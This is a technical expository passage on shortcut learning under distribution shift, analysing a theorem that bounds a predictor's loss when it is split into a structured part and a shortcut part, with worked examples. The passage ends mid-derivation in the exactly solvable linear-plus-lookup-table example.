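# Splitting a Learned Predictor into a Structured Part and a Shortcut Part: Consequences for Loss under Distribution Shift

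## Training data, shifted data and shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a trained predictor relies on patterns that hold in its training data but fail elsewhere. For example, an image classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them will do well on farm photographs but miss a cow on a beach. Testing it on more farm photographs will not reveal the problem, because grass still predicts cows in them. One way to study shortcuts is to write the predictor as a sum of two parts, one that captures a relation that holds beyond the training data and one that fits patterns found only in that data. How training divides the fit between the two parts then determines how much accuracy the predictor keeps when the data change.

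### Origin of the term

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) proposed "shortcut learning" as a common name for failures that researchers had previously described separately, as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, or the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that supposedly could count). Animal psychologists already knew the phenomenon as unintended cue learning. For example, rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint. Similarly, a pneumonia detector worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

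Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test examples from the same source as the training examples but fails on systematically different ones. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned to tell them apart by position. Its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on similar pictures, so a test on such pictures can't show which one the network learned.

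The term "shortcut" still has no single formal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three readings in current use: a feature that gives high accuracy until the distribution shifts, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can overturn. The first is the easiest to work with mathematically because it needs only two distributions and a measure of error.

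### Loss on two distributions

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns an output f(x), such as a score for "boat". Training selects f from a hypothesis class, the set of all functions the model could represent. Write z(x) for the target, the output that would be correct. The squared loss of f under a distribution P is its average squared error on inputs from P:

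L_P(f) = E_P[(f(x) − z(x))²]

Let P be the training distribution and Q the shifted distribution on which the predictor will later be used. L_P is the in-distribution (ID) loss and L_Q is the out-of-distribution (OOD) loss. The target z is the same function under both distributions, so a picture of a boat keeps the same label, and only the frequency of different kinds of picture changes. Developers can estimate L_P by setting some training data aside, but estimating L_Q requires data from Q, which they often do not have.

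*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a boat on a blue background. The boat is a reliable feature, meaning that its relation to the label still holds after the shift. The blue background is a spurious feature because it goes with the label "boat" in the training pictures but not after the shift.

In an invented example, half the pictures show boats and half show trucks, with target +1 for a boat and −1 for a truck. One predictor uses only the object's outline and is right 95% of the time under both P and Q. A second uses only the background, returning +1 for blue and −1 otherwise. Under P, most boats are on blue water and most trucks are not, and this predictor is also right 95% of the time. Under Q, the backgrounds are shuffled at random, so it is right half the time. A wrong answer misses the target by 2, giving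 a squared error of 4. The table also includes a predictor that always returns 0 and the average of the first two predictors, assuming their mistakes are independent for each kind of object.

| Predictor | ID loss L_P | OOD loss L_Q |
|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Background only | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Average of the two | 0.105 | 0.60 |
| Always 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The outline and background predictors have the same ID loss, but their OOD losses differ by a factor of ten. The background predictor does worse under Q than always returning 0. The average has the lowest loss of the four under P because each feature offsets some of the other's errors. Its loss under Q, however, is three times that of the outline predictor.

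In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two problems that both appear in this table. A tie like the one between outline and background is underspecification: many predictors do equally well on held-out training data, and an arbitrary choice, even the random seed, can determine which one training returns. The advantage of the average is what they call a structural failure mode, in which the best predictor under P has to use the spurious feature. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was informative in the training images but would be missing when the classifier was used to help make a diagnosis.

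Real classifiers can also score similarly while relying on different features. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of image classifier built on Fisher vectors (summaries of local image patches). They tested both on a standard photograph collection, using a method that divides a classifier's output score among the pixels to show which regions produced it. On "boat", the older classifier had an average precision of 70.9% and the network 77.2%. The older classifier relied mainly on water at the bottom of the picture, while the network relied mainly on the boat's silhouette. When they were given a picture of a shipwreck on land, the wreck's outline still contributed to the network's score for "boat", but the older classifier labelled the picture "aeroplane".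 On "horse", the scores were closer, at 80.5% and 81.6%, but the older classifier depended heavily on a copyright watermark that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car, that classifier labelled the picture "horse".

Whether relying on a spurious feature does harm depends on Q as well as P, so it makes little sense to call a feature a shortcut without specifying the shift. Li (2026) studies a model with two binary features in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*. In one setting, the reliable feature agrees with the label 77.5% of the time both before and after the shift, while the shortcut feature agrees 90% of the time in training. With enough data, the trained classifier follows the shortcut. If the shortcut's agreement falls to 35% after the shift, the classifier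 is wrong 65% of the time. If it falls only to 85%, the classifier is wrong 15% of the time, which is still better than the 22.5% error rate from following the reliable feature.

### The predictor as a sum

When several predictors fit the training data equally well, the training loss alone cannot determine which one is chosen. The choice often depends on a penalty, also called regularisation, which is a term added to the training loss that grows with the size or complexity of the predictor. The standard example is the ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a number the developer chooses. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, and under plain gradient descent it is equivalent to a ridge penalty.

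To see what penalties do to shortcuts, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, write every function in the hypothesis class as

f = g + h

Here g, the structured part, comes from a constrained class G whose functions have similar loss under P and Q. The shortcut part h comes from a flexible class H that can fit P but does not fit the remaining error under Q. Training then chooses g and h together to minimise

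L_P(g + h) + R_G(g) + R_H(h)

where R_G and R_H are the penalties on the two parts. Neither penalty is ever negative, and each is zero for the zero function.

Both G and H contain the zero function, so training can set either part to zero without penalty. The candidates include purely structured predictors (g + 0), pure shortcuts (0 + h) and every mixture of the two, and the minimum of the objective is no higher than the value any of them achieves. So if some shortcut fits P well with a small penalty, the trained sum must also have low ID loss. This does not guarantee low loss on Q. Under further conditions, the main theorem bounds L_Q from below and above in terms of how well the structured class alone can fit the training data.

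Suppose every training boat is on blue water and every truck is on a road. In these pictures, the outline and the background carry the same information. The score could come from the outline, the background, or any mix of the two, and the sum g + h would be the same on every training example. All these splits therefore have the same training loss, so training ends at the one with the smallest total penalty.

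If a unit of output incurs a larger penalty when it comes from the background than from the outline, most of the score will come from the outline, and that contribution persists under Q. When the penalty is on squared weights, the split with the smallest penalty usually uses both features. Two equally penalised features that each carry half the score incur half the total penalty of one feature carrying all of it, since a half squared is a quarter. Raising the penalty on one feature reduces its share of the score, but not necessarily to zero.

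Penalties also matter when the splits do not fit equally well. Adding to the shortcut part lowers the objective only while it reduces the training loss by more than it increases the penalty. A pattern that the structured part cannot express may meet this condition, and if so it stays in the predictor.

None of this ensures that the penalties favour the right part. Xue and colleagues assume that they do in their theorem, and hypothesise that they tend to in practice because of weight decay, the bias of gradient-based training towards some solutions, and the limits that reinforcement learning commonly places on how far a model may move in training. One reason for doubt is that shortcuts are often simple, so a penalty on complexity may barely affect them. Bombari and Mondelli observe that a background tends to look much the same from one training picture to the next, which makes it easy to learn.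 Separately, the split of a given f into g and h is not unique in general.

### Three forms of the sum

Papers on this subject write the sum in terms of weights on two groups of features, two functions, or two models' log-probabilities.

Weights on two groups of features are the easiest to analyse. Let x_r be the reliable features of an input and x_s the spurious ones. A linear predictor is then w_r·x_r + w_s·x_s, with the first term as g and the second as h, and setting a block of weights to zero gives the zero function. Bombari and Mondelli fit this predictor to n examples with labels y_i by minimising

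(1/n) Σ_i (w_r·x_r,i + w_s·x_s,i − y_i)² + λ(‖w_r‖² + ‖w_s‖²)

The penalty applies the same λ to both groups of features, so it does not by itself favor the reliable ones. Any preference comes from how strongly each feature varies in the data and how closely the two groups are correlated. In the shifted distribution, the two groups are drawn independently of each other, which in the boat example means putting a truck in front of the water. Li's model is the smallest case, with one feature in each group and a ridge penalty on the two weights.

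Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, drop the requirement of linearity. They predict a number from two inputs by adding a function of one to a function of the other, fit both functions by squared loss on training data, and evaluate the sum after the inputs have shifted. As in the objective above, both classes contain the zero function. But neither function is a shortcut, because the true relation is itself a sum of this kind and all the error comes from having a finite sample. They show that the fitted sum is more robust to a shift in an input when the function of that input comes from the simpler class. In Xue and colleagues' setup, both parts take the same input, and h fails under Q by assumption, however much training data there is.

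The form with log-probabilities comes from language processing. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a "bias-only" model on a pattern they already know to be unreliable, such as questions that begin "What sport" often having the answer "tennis". They then train a main model in combination with it. For each possible answer, they add the two models' log-probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and then rescale the results so that the probabilities sum to one.

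In the boat example, suppose the bias-only model gives "boat" a probability of 0.9 whenever a picture contains blue. For a boat on water, the main model can output 0.5, which carries no information, and the combined probability is still 0.9. Learning about water would therefore reduce the training loss only a little. For a boat on a road, where the bias-only model gives 0.1, the main model would have to output almost 0.99 for the combined probability to reach 0.9. At test time, Clark and colleagues use only the main model.

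In the theorem of Xue and colleagues, the structured part is constrained and the shortcut part is flexible. Clark and colleagues do nearly the opposite. They use a simple model for the shortcut and a flexible one for the part they intend to keep, which they can do because they know in advance what the shortcut is.

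## Bounds on the loss of a structured part plus a shortcut part

Xue and colleagues' main theorem, Theorem 3.5, bounds the loss of the trained sum under both distributions. The ID bound depends on how well the shortcut part alone could fit the training data. The lower and upper OOD bounds depend on how well the structured part alone could fit the same data.

### The theorem

Write ĝ and ĥ for a pair that minimises the training objective L_P(g + h) + R_G(g) + R_H(h), and f̂ = ĝ + ĥ for the trained predictor. If several pairs tie, the theorem covers all of them. Two numbers describe what each part could achieve without the other:

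ε = the minimum of L_P(g) over all g in G

δ = the minimum of L_P(h) + R_H(h) over all h in H

The structured error ε includes only the training loss, whereas δ also includes the penalty. δ is therefore the lowest value the whole training objective can take when g is zero.

The transfer premise limits how far the shift can change the loss of a structured function. It requires a constant γ ≥ 1 such that every g in G satisfies

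(1/γ) L_P(g) ≤ L_Q(g) ≤ γ L_P(g)

The failure premise concerns the residual r = z − ĝ, which is the part of the target that the learned structured part misses. It requires a constant C > 0 such that

E_Q[(ĥ(x) − r(x))²] ≥ C · E_Q[r(x)²]

Even when the shortcut part reduces the error under Q as much as possible, the remaining error is at least a fraction C of the residual's squared size.

The penalty premise sets one condition for each part. Shortcuts with large outputs must incur large penalties, so there must be constants a_P and a_Q such that every h in H satisfies

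E_P[h(x)²] ≤ a_P R_H(h) and E_Q[h(x)²] ≤ a_Q R_H(h)

For example, if a_Q is 10, a shortcut whose squared output averages 1 under Q has a penalty of at least 0.1. Some structured function g\* must reach the lowest training loss ε with a penalty R_G(g\*) ≤ ρ.

Under these premises,

L_P(f̂) ≤ δ

(C/γ) ε ≤ L_Q(f̂) ≤ C2 (ε + ρ), where C2 = 4γ + 4γ a_P + 2 a_Q

Suppose a shortcut fits the training data almost perfectly at a small penalty, while no structured function fits it nearly as well. Then δ is small and ε is large, so the predictor has low ID loss, and its OOD loss is high unless C/γ is tiny.

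### The proof

All three bounds follow from a few lines of algebra. The upper bounds come from comparing the trained pair with a simpler pair that training could have produced instead.

For the ID bound, the simpler pair is (0, h), a pure shortcut. Training could have chosen it because G contains the zero function, and its structured part has no penalty. Since the trained pair minimises the objective,

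L_P(f̂) + R_G(ĝ) + R_H(ĥ) ≤ L_P(h) + R_H(h)

This holds for every h in H, including the one that makes the right-hand side equal to δ. The penalties on the left are never negative, so dropping them gives L_P(f̂) ≤ δ.

The lower bound on OOD loss starts by rewriting the error. Since f̂ − z = ĝ + ĥ − z = ĥ − r, the OOD loss of the trained predictor is the shortcut's squared error on the residual. Then

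L_Q(f̂) = E_Q[(ĥ − r)²] ≥ C · E_Q[r²] = C · L_Q(ĝ) ≥ (C/γ) L_P(ĝ) ≥ (C/γ) ε

The first inequality is the failure premise. The equality after it holds because r is the error of ĝ, up to sign. The second inequality is the left half of the transfer premise, and the last one holds because no structured function has a training loss below ε.

For the upper bound, the simpler pair is (g\*, 0), the best structured fit with no shortcut. Its objective is at most ε + ρ, so

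L_P(f̂) + R_G(ĝ) + R_H(ĥ) ≤ ε + ρ

Both the ID loss L_P(f̂) and the shortcut penalty R_H(ĥ) are therefore at most ε + ρ. The remaining steps carry this over to Q, using the fact that (u + v)² ≤ 2u² + 2v² for any two numbers. The OOD error of f̂ is the error of ĝ plus the output of ĥ, so

L_Q(f̂) ≤ 2 L_Q(ĝ) + 2 E_Q[ĥ²] ≤ 2γ L_P(ĝ) + 2 a_Q R_H(ĥ)

Under P, the error of ĝ is the error of f̂ minus the output of ĥ, so

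L_P(ĝ) ≤ 2 L_P(f̂) + 2 E_P[ĥ²] ≤ 2 L_P(f̂) + 2 a_P R_H(ĥ)

Substituting the second line into the first gives

L_Q(f̂) ≤ 4γ L_P(f̂) + (4γ a_P + 2 a_Q) R_H(ĥ)

Replacing L_P(f̂) and R_H(ĥ) by ε + ρ gives C2 (ε + ρ). The argument has to use ĝ as an intermediate step because the premises don't directly specify how the loss of the whole sum changes between P and Q. The constant a_P comes from removing the shortcut's output under P, and a_Q comes from adding it back under Q.

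The bounds rest on different premises:

| Bound | What the proof uses |
|---|---|
| L_P(f̂) ≤ δ | G contains zero; penalties are never negative |
| L_Q(f̂) ≥ (C/γ) ε | Failure premise; left half of the transfer premise |
| L_Q(f̂) ≤ C2 (ε + ρ) | H contains zero; right half of the transfer premise; penalty premise |

### Stronger bounds from the same proof

The proof gives stronger bounds than the theorem states. The comparison with (g\*, 0) also bounds the ID loss, so the ID loss is at most the smaller of δ and ε + ρ. Also, L_P(f̂) + R_H(ĥ) is at most ε + ρ, so the theorem still holds if C2, which is the sum of 4γ and 4γ a_P + 2 a_Q, is replaced by the larger of those two terms.

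The lower bound also has a sharper form. Stopping the chain one step early gives

L_Q(f̂) ≥ (C/γ) L_P(ĝ)

L_P(ĝ) is the training loss of the structured part that training learned, and ε is the training loss of the best structured function available. L_P(ĝ) can be much larger than ε. For example, if training leaves the structured part at zero, L_P(ĝ) is E_P[z²], the mean square of the target, even when another structured function fits perfectly and ε is zero.

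The earlier case of boats and trucks in which outline and background carry the same information in training shows how much this matters. The target and both signals are +1 for a boat and −1 for a truck. Let g be t times the outline signal, with penalty 0.01t², and let h be s times the background signal, with penalty 0.1s². The training loss is (1 − t − s)², and the training loss plus the penalties is lowest at t ≈ 0.90 and s ≈ 0.09. With the backgrounds shuffled under Q as before, the OOD loss is (1 − t)² + s². If the two penalties are swapped, so that the background has the smaller penalty, the weights become t ≈ 0.09 and s ≈ 0.90.

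| | Outline cheaper | Background cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| ID loss of the trained sum | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| OOD loss of the trained sum | 0.018 | 1.64 |
| Theorem's lower bound, (C/γ) ε | 0 | 0 |
| Sharper lower bound, (C/γ) L_P(ĝ) | 0.0098 | 0.83 |
| Theorem's upper bound, C2 (ε + ρ) | 0.64 | 60.4 |

In both columns γ is 1, because the outline is equally reliable under P and Q, and the failure premise holds with C = 1. A structured function with t = 1 fits perfectly, so ε is zero and the theorem's lower bound is vacuous. The sharper bound reflects that most of the score in the second column comes from the background after training. Using it requires separating ĝ from the trained predictor and measuring ĝ's loss, whereas ε depends only on the class G and the training distribution.

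The constants a_P, a_Q and ρ do not appear in the lower bound. The bound holds for any pair (g, h) whose shortcut part fails on the residual, whether or not the pair minimises any objective. Penalties matter to the bound only because they determine which pair training returns, and so which pair must satisfy the failure premise.

### What the transfer premise assumes

The transfer premise applies to every function in G, including ones that training would never choose. For the zero function, the loss is the average squared target, so E_P[z²] and E_Q[z²] can differ by at most a factor of γ. With labels of +1 and −1, both averages equal 1, so this adds no restriction. But in a regression problem whose targets are typically about 1 in training and about 10 after the shift, γ must be at least 100, which makes C2 at least 400 even before any penalty is included.

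At the other extreme, the premise implies that a structured function with zero loss under P must also have zero loss under Q, since γ times zero is zero. Underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues describe it, in which equally good predictors behave differently after a shift, therefore cannot occur among functions in G that fit P perfectly. If G can represent the target, the premise assumes much of what one would want to know about generalisation. In the earlier example with features that were right 95% of the time, adding the background predictor to G would raise γ from 1 to at least 10.

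Adding a small constant to the premise makes it easier to satisfy. Suppose the loss of a structured function under either distribution is at most γ times its loss under the other, plus a constant τ. The same proof then gives a lower bound of (C/γ)(ε − τ) and an upper bound of C2 (ε + ρ) + 2τ. A structured function that fits the training distribution perfectly could then have some error after the shift, and the theorem would still be useful as long as τ is small.

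Statisticians had already used conditions of this kind over a whole class of functions. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) defines a "transfer-exponent", which limits a function's excess error under Q (its error beyond that of the best function in the class) given its excess error under P. If the exponent is 2 and the constant is 1, an excess of 0.01 under P permits an excess of up to 0.1 under Q. This limit is looser than a fixed factor when errors are small. It is only an upper limit, so a function may do much better under Q than under P. The condition corresponds to the right half of the transfer premise, which the upper bound needs. The lower bound also needs the left half, because without it a structured part with high training loss might be accurate under Q.

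Enlarging G never increases ε, the best training loss, but it also never decreases γ, the largest factor by which any function in G changes between P and Q. Determining when a class keeps γ small is a separate problem that requires assumptions about the inputs.

### What the failure premise assumes

The left side of the failure premise is L_Q(f̂), and E_Q[r²] on the right is L_Q(ĝ). The premise can therefore be written without the residual:

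L_Q(f̂) ≥ C · L_Q(ĝ)

The theorem requires that adding the shortcut part to the structured part ĝ leaves at least a fraction C of ĝ's OOD loss. If ĝ has some error under Q, the largest C that works for a given trained pair is L_Q(f̂)/L_Q(ĝ), where f̂ is the full trained predictor. Computing this ratio requires the OOD loss of f̂, which the theorem is supposed to bound.

Some cases show what values C can take. If ĥ is zero on every input from Q, the whole residual remains and C = 1. If ĥ equals half the residual, the other half remains, and squaring it gives C = 1/4. If ĥ is minus the residual, the error is twice the residual and C = 4, so the predictor would do better without its shortcut part. If ĥ equals the residual exactly, the sum is perfect under Q. No positive C then works, unless the residual was zero to begin with. More generally, the ratio is

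1 + (E_Q[ĥ²] − 2 E_Q[ĥ r]) / E_Q[r²]

so it is at least 1 whenever the shortcut's output is uncorrelated with the residual under Q, in the sense that E_Q[ĥ r] = 0. The shuffled backgrounds meet this condition. A spurious feature that stays partly informative after the shift can push the ratio below 1, and the lower bound becomes weaker because the shortcut is doing some useful work.

Because the premise concerns only the trained pair, it assumes much of what a lower bound should explain. According to the bound, a network has high OOD loss because its structured part is inaccurate and its shortcut part does not make up for this under Q, but the second reason is an assumption. The bound explains more when C comes from facts available before training, such as how a feature relates to the target after the shift.

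Extending the premise to every function in H would avoid the dependence on training, but the premise would then often be false, because a class flexible enough to fit anything under P may also contain functions that fit the residual under Q. In the example that Xue and colleagues solve exactly, H contains every function on the inputs, and the premise holds only because the penalty keeps the trained shortcut at zero wherever there is no training data.

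### What the penalty premise assumes

The condition with a_Q is hard to meet because a developer must choose the penalty without data from Q. The penalty has to increase with the size of the shortcut's outputs, even on inputs that may never appear in training. A penalty on the squared size of a function over all possible inputs can do this, but one that measures only outputs on training pictures would not penalize a shortcut that returns zero on all of them and huge values elsewhere.

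The premise formally requires only that a_P, a_Q and ρ be finite. It does not require shortcuts to be harder to learn than structure, although that is the informal idea behind it. The boats example satisfies the premise whether the outline or the background is easier to learn, but the upper bound is 0.64 in the first case and 60.4 in the second. A predictor that always returns 0 has an OOD loss of 1 in that example, so only the bound of 0.64 is informative.

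It is possible to say exactly how much cheaper structure has to be. By the penalty premise, R_H(h) is at least E_P[h²]/a_P, so the objective for a pure shortcut is at least the average of (h − z)² + h²/a_P. For each input, the choice of h that makes this smallest leaves z²/(1 + a_P). Hence

δ ≥ E_P[z²] / (1 + a_P)

A small δ therefore forces a_P to be large, and C2 with it. Since C2 is at least 4γ(1 + a_P), and the zero predictor's OOD loss is at most γ E_P[z²], the theorem's upper bound satisfies

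C2 (ε + ρ) ≥ 4 · ((ε + ρ)/δ) · L_Q(0)

The upper bound can therefore be lower than the loss of the predictor that always returns 0 only if ε + ρ is less than a quarter of δ. With the smaller constant from the same proof, the threshold is half of δ. With either constant, the theorem guarantees nothing about OOD accuracy unless a structured fit achieves a clearly lower training objective than the best pure shortcut.

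Turning both penalties up or down together does not remove this requirement. Multiplying R_G and R_H by a number λ divides a_P and a_Q by λ and multiplies ρ by λ. If A stands for 4γ a_P + 2 a_Q before the change, the upper bound becomes

(4γ + A/λ)(ε + λρ) = 4γε + Aρ + 4γλρ + Aε/λ

The term Aρ does not depend on λ, and it is small only if the structured fit has a small penalty compared with a shortcut whose outputs are of similar size. When ε is positive, a very weak penalty also makes the last term very large. In the boats example, ε = 0 and Aρ stays at 0.6 as λ goes to zero. The actual OOD loss does not vanish either, because about a tenth of the score still comes from the background however weak the two penalties become.

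Experiments on memorisation support the idea that, at least for some networks, the outcome depends on which part needs smaller parameters to produce the same outputs. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on test examples only much later. They simulated a predictor that adds two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by a learned weight. The first table gave the right answers on both training and test inputs. The second, which acted as the shortcut, was right on training inputs but confidently wrong on test inputs. When the first table needed smaller parameters to produce the same outputs but was learned more slowly, weight decay eventually shifted the predictor towards it and the test loss fell. When the first table needed larger parameters than the second,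 the test loss stayed high throughout training.

Whether memorising or generalising takes fewer parameters can depend on the amount of data. Varma and colleagues point out that memorising another example takes more parameters, while a general rule that already covers the example needs no change. They predicted a critical dataset size below which memorising takes fewer parameters. In line with this, a network that had already generalised returned to poor test accuracy when they trained it further on a sufficiently small dataset.

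A background shortcut differs from memorisation because the length of its description does not grow with the number of pictures. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total length is the length of the predictor's description plus N times the average length per example needed to correct its errors, where N is the number of training examples. They tested this on the task of telling small digits from large ones in images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape was the reliable feature, and they added a colour and a small watermark whose relation to the label varied between subsets of the data.

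Colour was easier to learn than shape but predicted the label less well. Networks relied on colour when the dataset size N was small and switched to shape as N grew. The watermarks were harder to learn than shape, because networks had to memorise many distinct patterns, but they predicted the label better within the training distribution. With watermarks present, networks relied on shape at intermediate N and switched to the watermarks once N was large enough. The dataset sizes at which Marty and colleagues predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which networks switched.

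Their objective has a similar form to the theorem's, although it does not use squared loss. Dividing the total description length by N gives an average error plus a penalty of strength 1/N, so increasing N acts like reducing λ. In the watermark experiments, shape alone could not predict as well as shape and watermarks together, which corresponds to a positive ε. The term Aε/λ then grows in proportion to N, so the theorem's guarantee weakens as N grows, which is also when the networks turn to the shortcut. The colour shortcut has a shorter description than the structured function but fits less well, so more data leads to the structured function even though the penalty is lower for the shortcut. The penalty premise is easier to satisfy for some shortcuts than others, and whether it gives a useful bound can change with the size of the training set.

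Researchers also disagree about whether the size of the weights is the right measure of the penalty. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes counterexamples to the weight-based explanations of grokking. Kumar and colleagues saw grokking on modular addition without weight decay, and the overall size of the weights rose as the network began to generalise. Golechha reported similar behaviour on handwritten digits with a modified loss. Some other penalty could still explain grokking, but then a_P, a_Q and ρ would refer to a quantity that nobody has identified or measured.

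Both comparisons in the proof require the trained pair to minimise a definite objective. This affects how the theorem applies to real networks, because Xue and colleagues count gradient descent's implicit preference for some solutions as regularisation and trained their own looped Transformers without weight decay. Such a preference fits the proof only if it amounts to minimising some R_G(g) + R_H(h) alongside the loss. Xue and colleagues note that the two penalties need not separate perfectly. A bounded interaction between them adds terms to the bounds but leaves the argument otherwise intact.

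### Exact expectations and finite samples

The theorem defines every loss as an expectation over a whole distribution and assumes that training finds an exact minimum. The bounds therefore leave out the error caused by training on a limited number of examples, which is the only kind of error in Simchowitz and colleagues' setting.

Letting P stand for the training sample would not fill the gap. The algebra would still hold, but the transfer premise would then have to relate each structured function's loss on that sample to its loss under Q. A structured function that fits every example in the sample would have to be perfect under Q, which is usually false for a rich class G because some functions will fit the sample by chance. A version for real datasets would therefore need a further bound on how much the loss of structured functions can differ between the sample and P. It would also have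 to allow for training that stops before reaching a minimum.

### More reasoning steps

Xue and colleagues use the theorem to explain why training a model to reason for longer might improve its OOD accuracy after its ID accuracy has stopped rising. Each number of reasoning steps, k, has its own classes G and H, and hence its own ε, δ and ρ. In a looped Transformer, which applies the same block of network layers repeatedly, k is the number of repetitions. In a language model that writes out its reasoning, k corresponds to the length of the text that training allows.

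They consider a case in which the shortcut class is already very expressive at small k, so δ is small from the start. The ID loss therefore starts low and has little room to improve. The structured class needs more steps before it can represent the target, so ε falls slowly. While ε is large, the lower bound keeps the OOD loss high. Once ε and ρ are both small enough, the upper bound forces the OOD loss down. The ID loss may keep falling too, since it is also at most ε + ρ, but a drop from one tiny value to another would be hard to see in an accuracy plot.

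This explanation requires limits on how γ and C vary with k, but the theorem treats each k separately and provides none. If C/γ approached zero as k grew, the lower bound could vanish while ε remained large, and the OOD loss would no longer have to track the progress of the structured part. If ε halved with each step while γ doubled, the upper bound would never fall, because C2 is at least 4γ. The constants a_P and a_Q must also stay bounded. γ could plausibly grow with k, because repeating a computation can amplify small errors on unfamiliar inputs, and because adding functions to the class as k grows can only increase γ.

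Even with fixed constants, the OOD loss can rise from one k to the next while both bounds fall, because it can lie anywhere between them. An improvement from one k to a larger one is guaranteed only if the upper bound at the larger k is below the lower bound at the smaller k. With C = 1 and γ = 2, this requires ε + ρ at the larger k to be less than a sixteenth of ε at the smaller k, and the terms with a_P and a_Q make the requirement stricter. Xue and colleagues give a numerical example in which such an improvement can be proved.

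The gap between the bounds also matters when training can produce different solutions. The theorem holds for any minimiser, but two minimisers with the same objective can have different OOD losses within the bounds. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped Transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. Runs with similar ID accuracy differed widely on the longer numbers, although they could not tell whether the runs had reached exact minima. The standard deviation of OOD accuracy across runs was 0.087 for models trained with 20 loops and 0.122 when the number of loops matched the number of digits. For ordinary Transformers with 3 and 60 layers, which did poorly on long numbers in every run, it was 0.009 and 0.005.

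Raising the fixed number of loops from 10 to 15 and then 20 helped the average model handle longer numbers, which is consistent with Xue and colleagues' account, but it also increased the variation between runs. Kuo and colleagues scored each answer at whichever loop count gave the best result, so stopping at the wrong loop cannot fully explain the differences. Either these runs were not close to minima, in which case the theorem does not apply to them directly, or the constants must leave a wide gap between the bounds. Varying the number of loops at random during training made the runs more alike, although too wide a range lowered the typical accuracy again. The number of loops alone therefore did not determine which solution training reached.

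Xue and colleagues acknowledge that some "seemingly natural" shortcuts may persist with little penalty as k grows, in which case more reasoning steps may not improve OOD performance. In the theorem's terms, such a shortcut has large outputs under Q and a small R_H, which makes a_Q large. The upper bound can then remain too high to be useful even when the structured class fits the target perfectly.

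## An example that can be solved exactly

Xue and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an example small enough to check by hand. The structured part is a linear function that can represent more targets with each reasoning step, and the shortcut part is a lookup table. They verify the premises and compute the bounds, but they do not solve for the trained predictor. The solution below is new. It gives the true losses to compare with the bounds and allows the two penalties to be changed separately.

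### A linear rule and a lookup table

An input u is a list of p numbers, each +1 or −1, so the possible inputs are the corners of a p-dimensional cube. The training distribution P is uniform over the corners with u_1 = +1, and the shifted distribution Q is uniform over those with u_1 = −1. Each distribution covers M = 2^(p−1) corners, and they have none in common. The target is linear, with coefficients θ_i that are zero or positive:

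z(u) = θ_1 u_1 + … + θ_p u_p

The structured part multiplies each coordinate by its own weight w_i, repeats this k times, and adds up the results:

g(u) = w_1^k u_1 + … + w_p^k u_p, with 0 ≤ w_i ≤ τ

The cap τ is slightly above 1, so more steps allow larger coefficients. With τ = 1.1, the largest possible coefficient is 1.1 after one step and 2.14 after eight.

The shortcut part h is a table with one entry for each corner of the cube. It depends only on the original input, so extra steps do not change what it can represent. Xue and colleagues compare h to the unconstrained capacity of a very large network, such as a language model that learns to answer mathematics questions with little step-by-step working. The penalties are λ times the sum of the squared weights and λ times the sum of the squared table entries.

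All the premises hold. Under both P and Q, the product of two different coordinates averages to zero and the square of each coordinate is 1, so the loss of g is Σ(θ_i − w_i^k)² under either distribution, and γ = 1. Table entries for the corners in Q have no effect on the training loss but would add to the penalty, so training leaves them at zero. The whole residual therefore remains under Q, and C = 1. The table's squared output is an average over M corners, while its penalty is a sum over entries, so a_P = a_Q = 1/(λM).

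The value γ = 1 depends on the structured class having no constant term. If it had one, the class would contain the function 2u_2 + u_1 − 1, which equals the target 2u_2 on every training input, where u_1 is 1, but differs from it by 2 on every input from Q. No finite γ would then satisfy the transfer premise.

In their numerical example, Xue and colleagues take p = 8, so M = 128, with τ = 1.1 and λ = 0.00001. The coefficient θ_2 is 2 and the others are zero, so the target is twice the second coordinate. The shift changes only the first coordinate, which does not affect the target. The table still fails under Q because flipping u_1 leads to an entry that training never filled in. A table indexed by the other seven coordinates would have worked perfectly.

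### Eliminating the table

Let the two penalties have separate strengths, λ_G for the weights and λ_H for the table. For any fixed weights, the best table is easy to find because each entry affects only one corner. If the structured part misses the target by r at some training corner, the entry b for that corner minimises

(1/M)(b − r)² + λ_H b²

The minimum is at b = r/(1 + λ_H M). The error that remains after adding the entry is κr, where

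κ = λ_H M / (1 + λ_H M)

Substituting this b back in and adding up over the M corners gives κ times the average of r², and that average is Σ(θ_i − w_i^k)². What is left is an objective in the weights alone:

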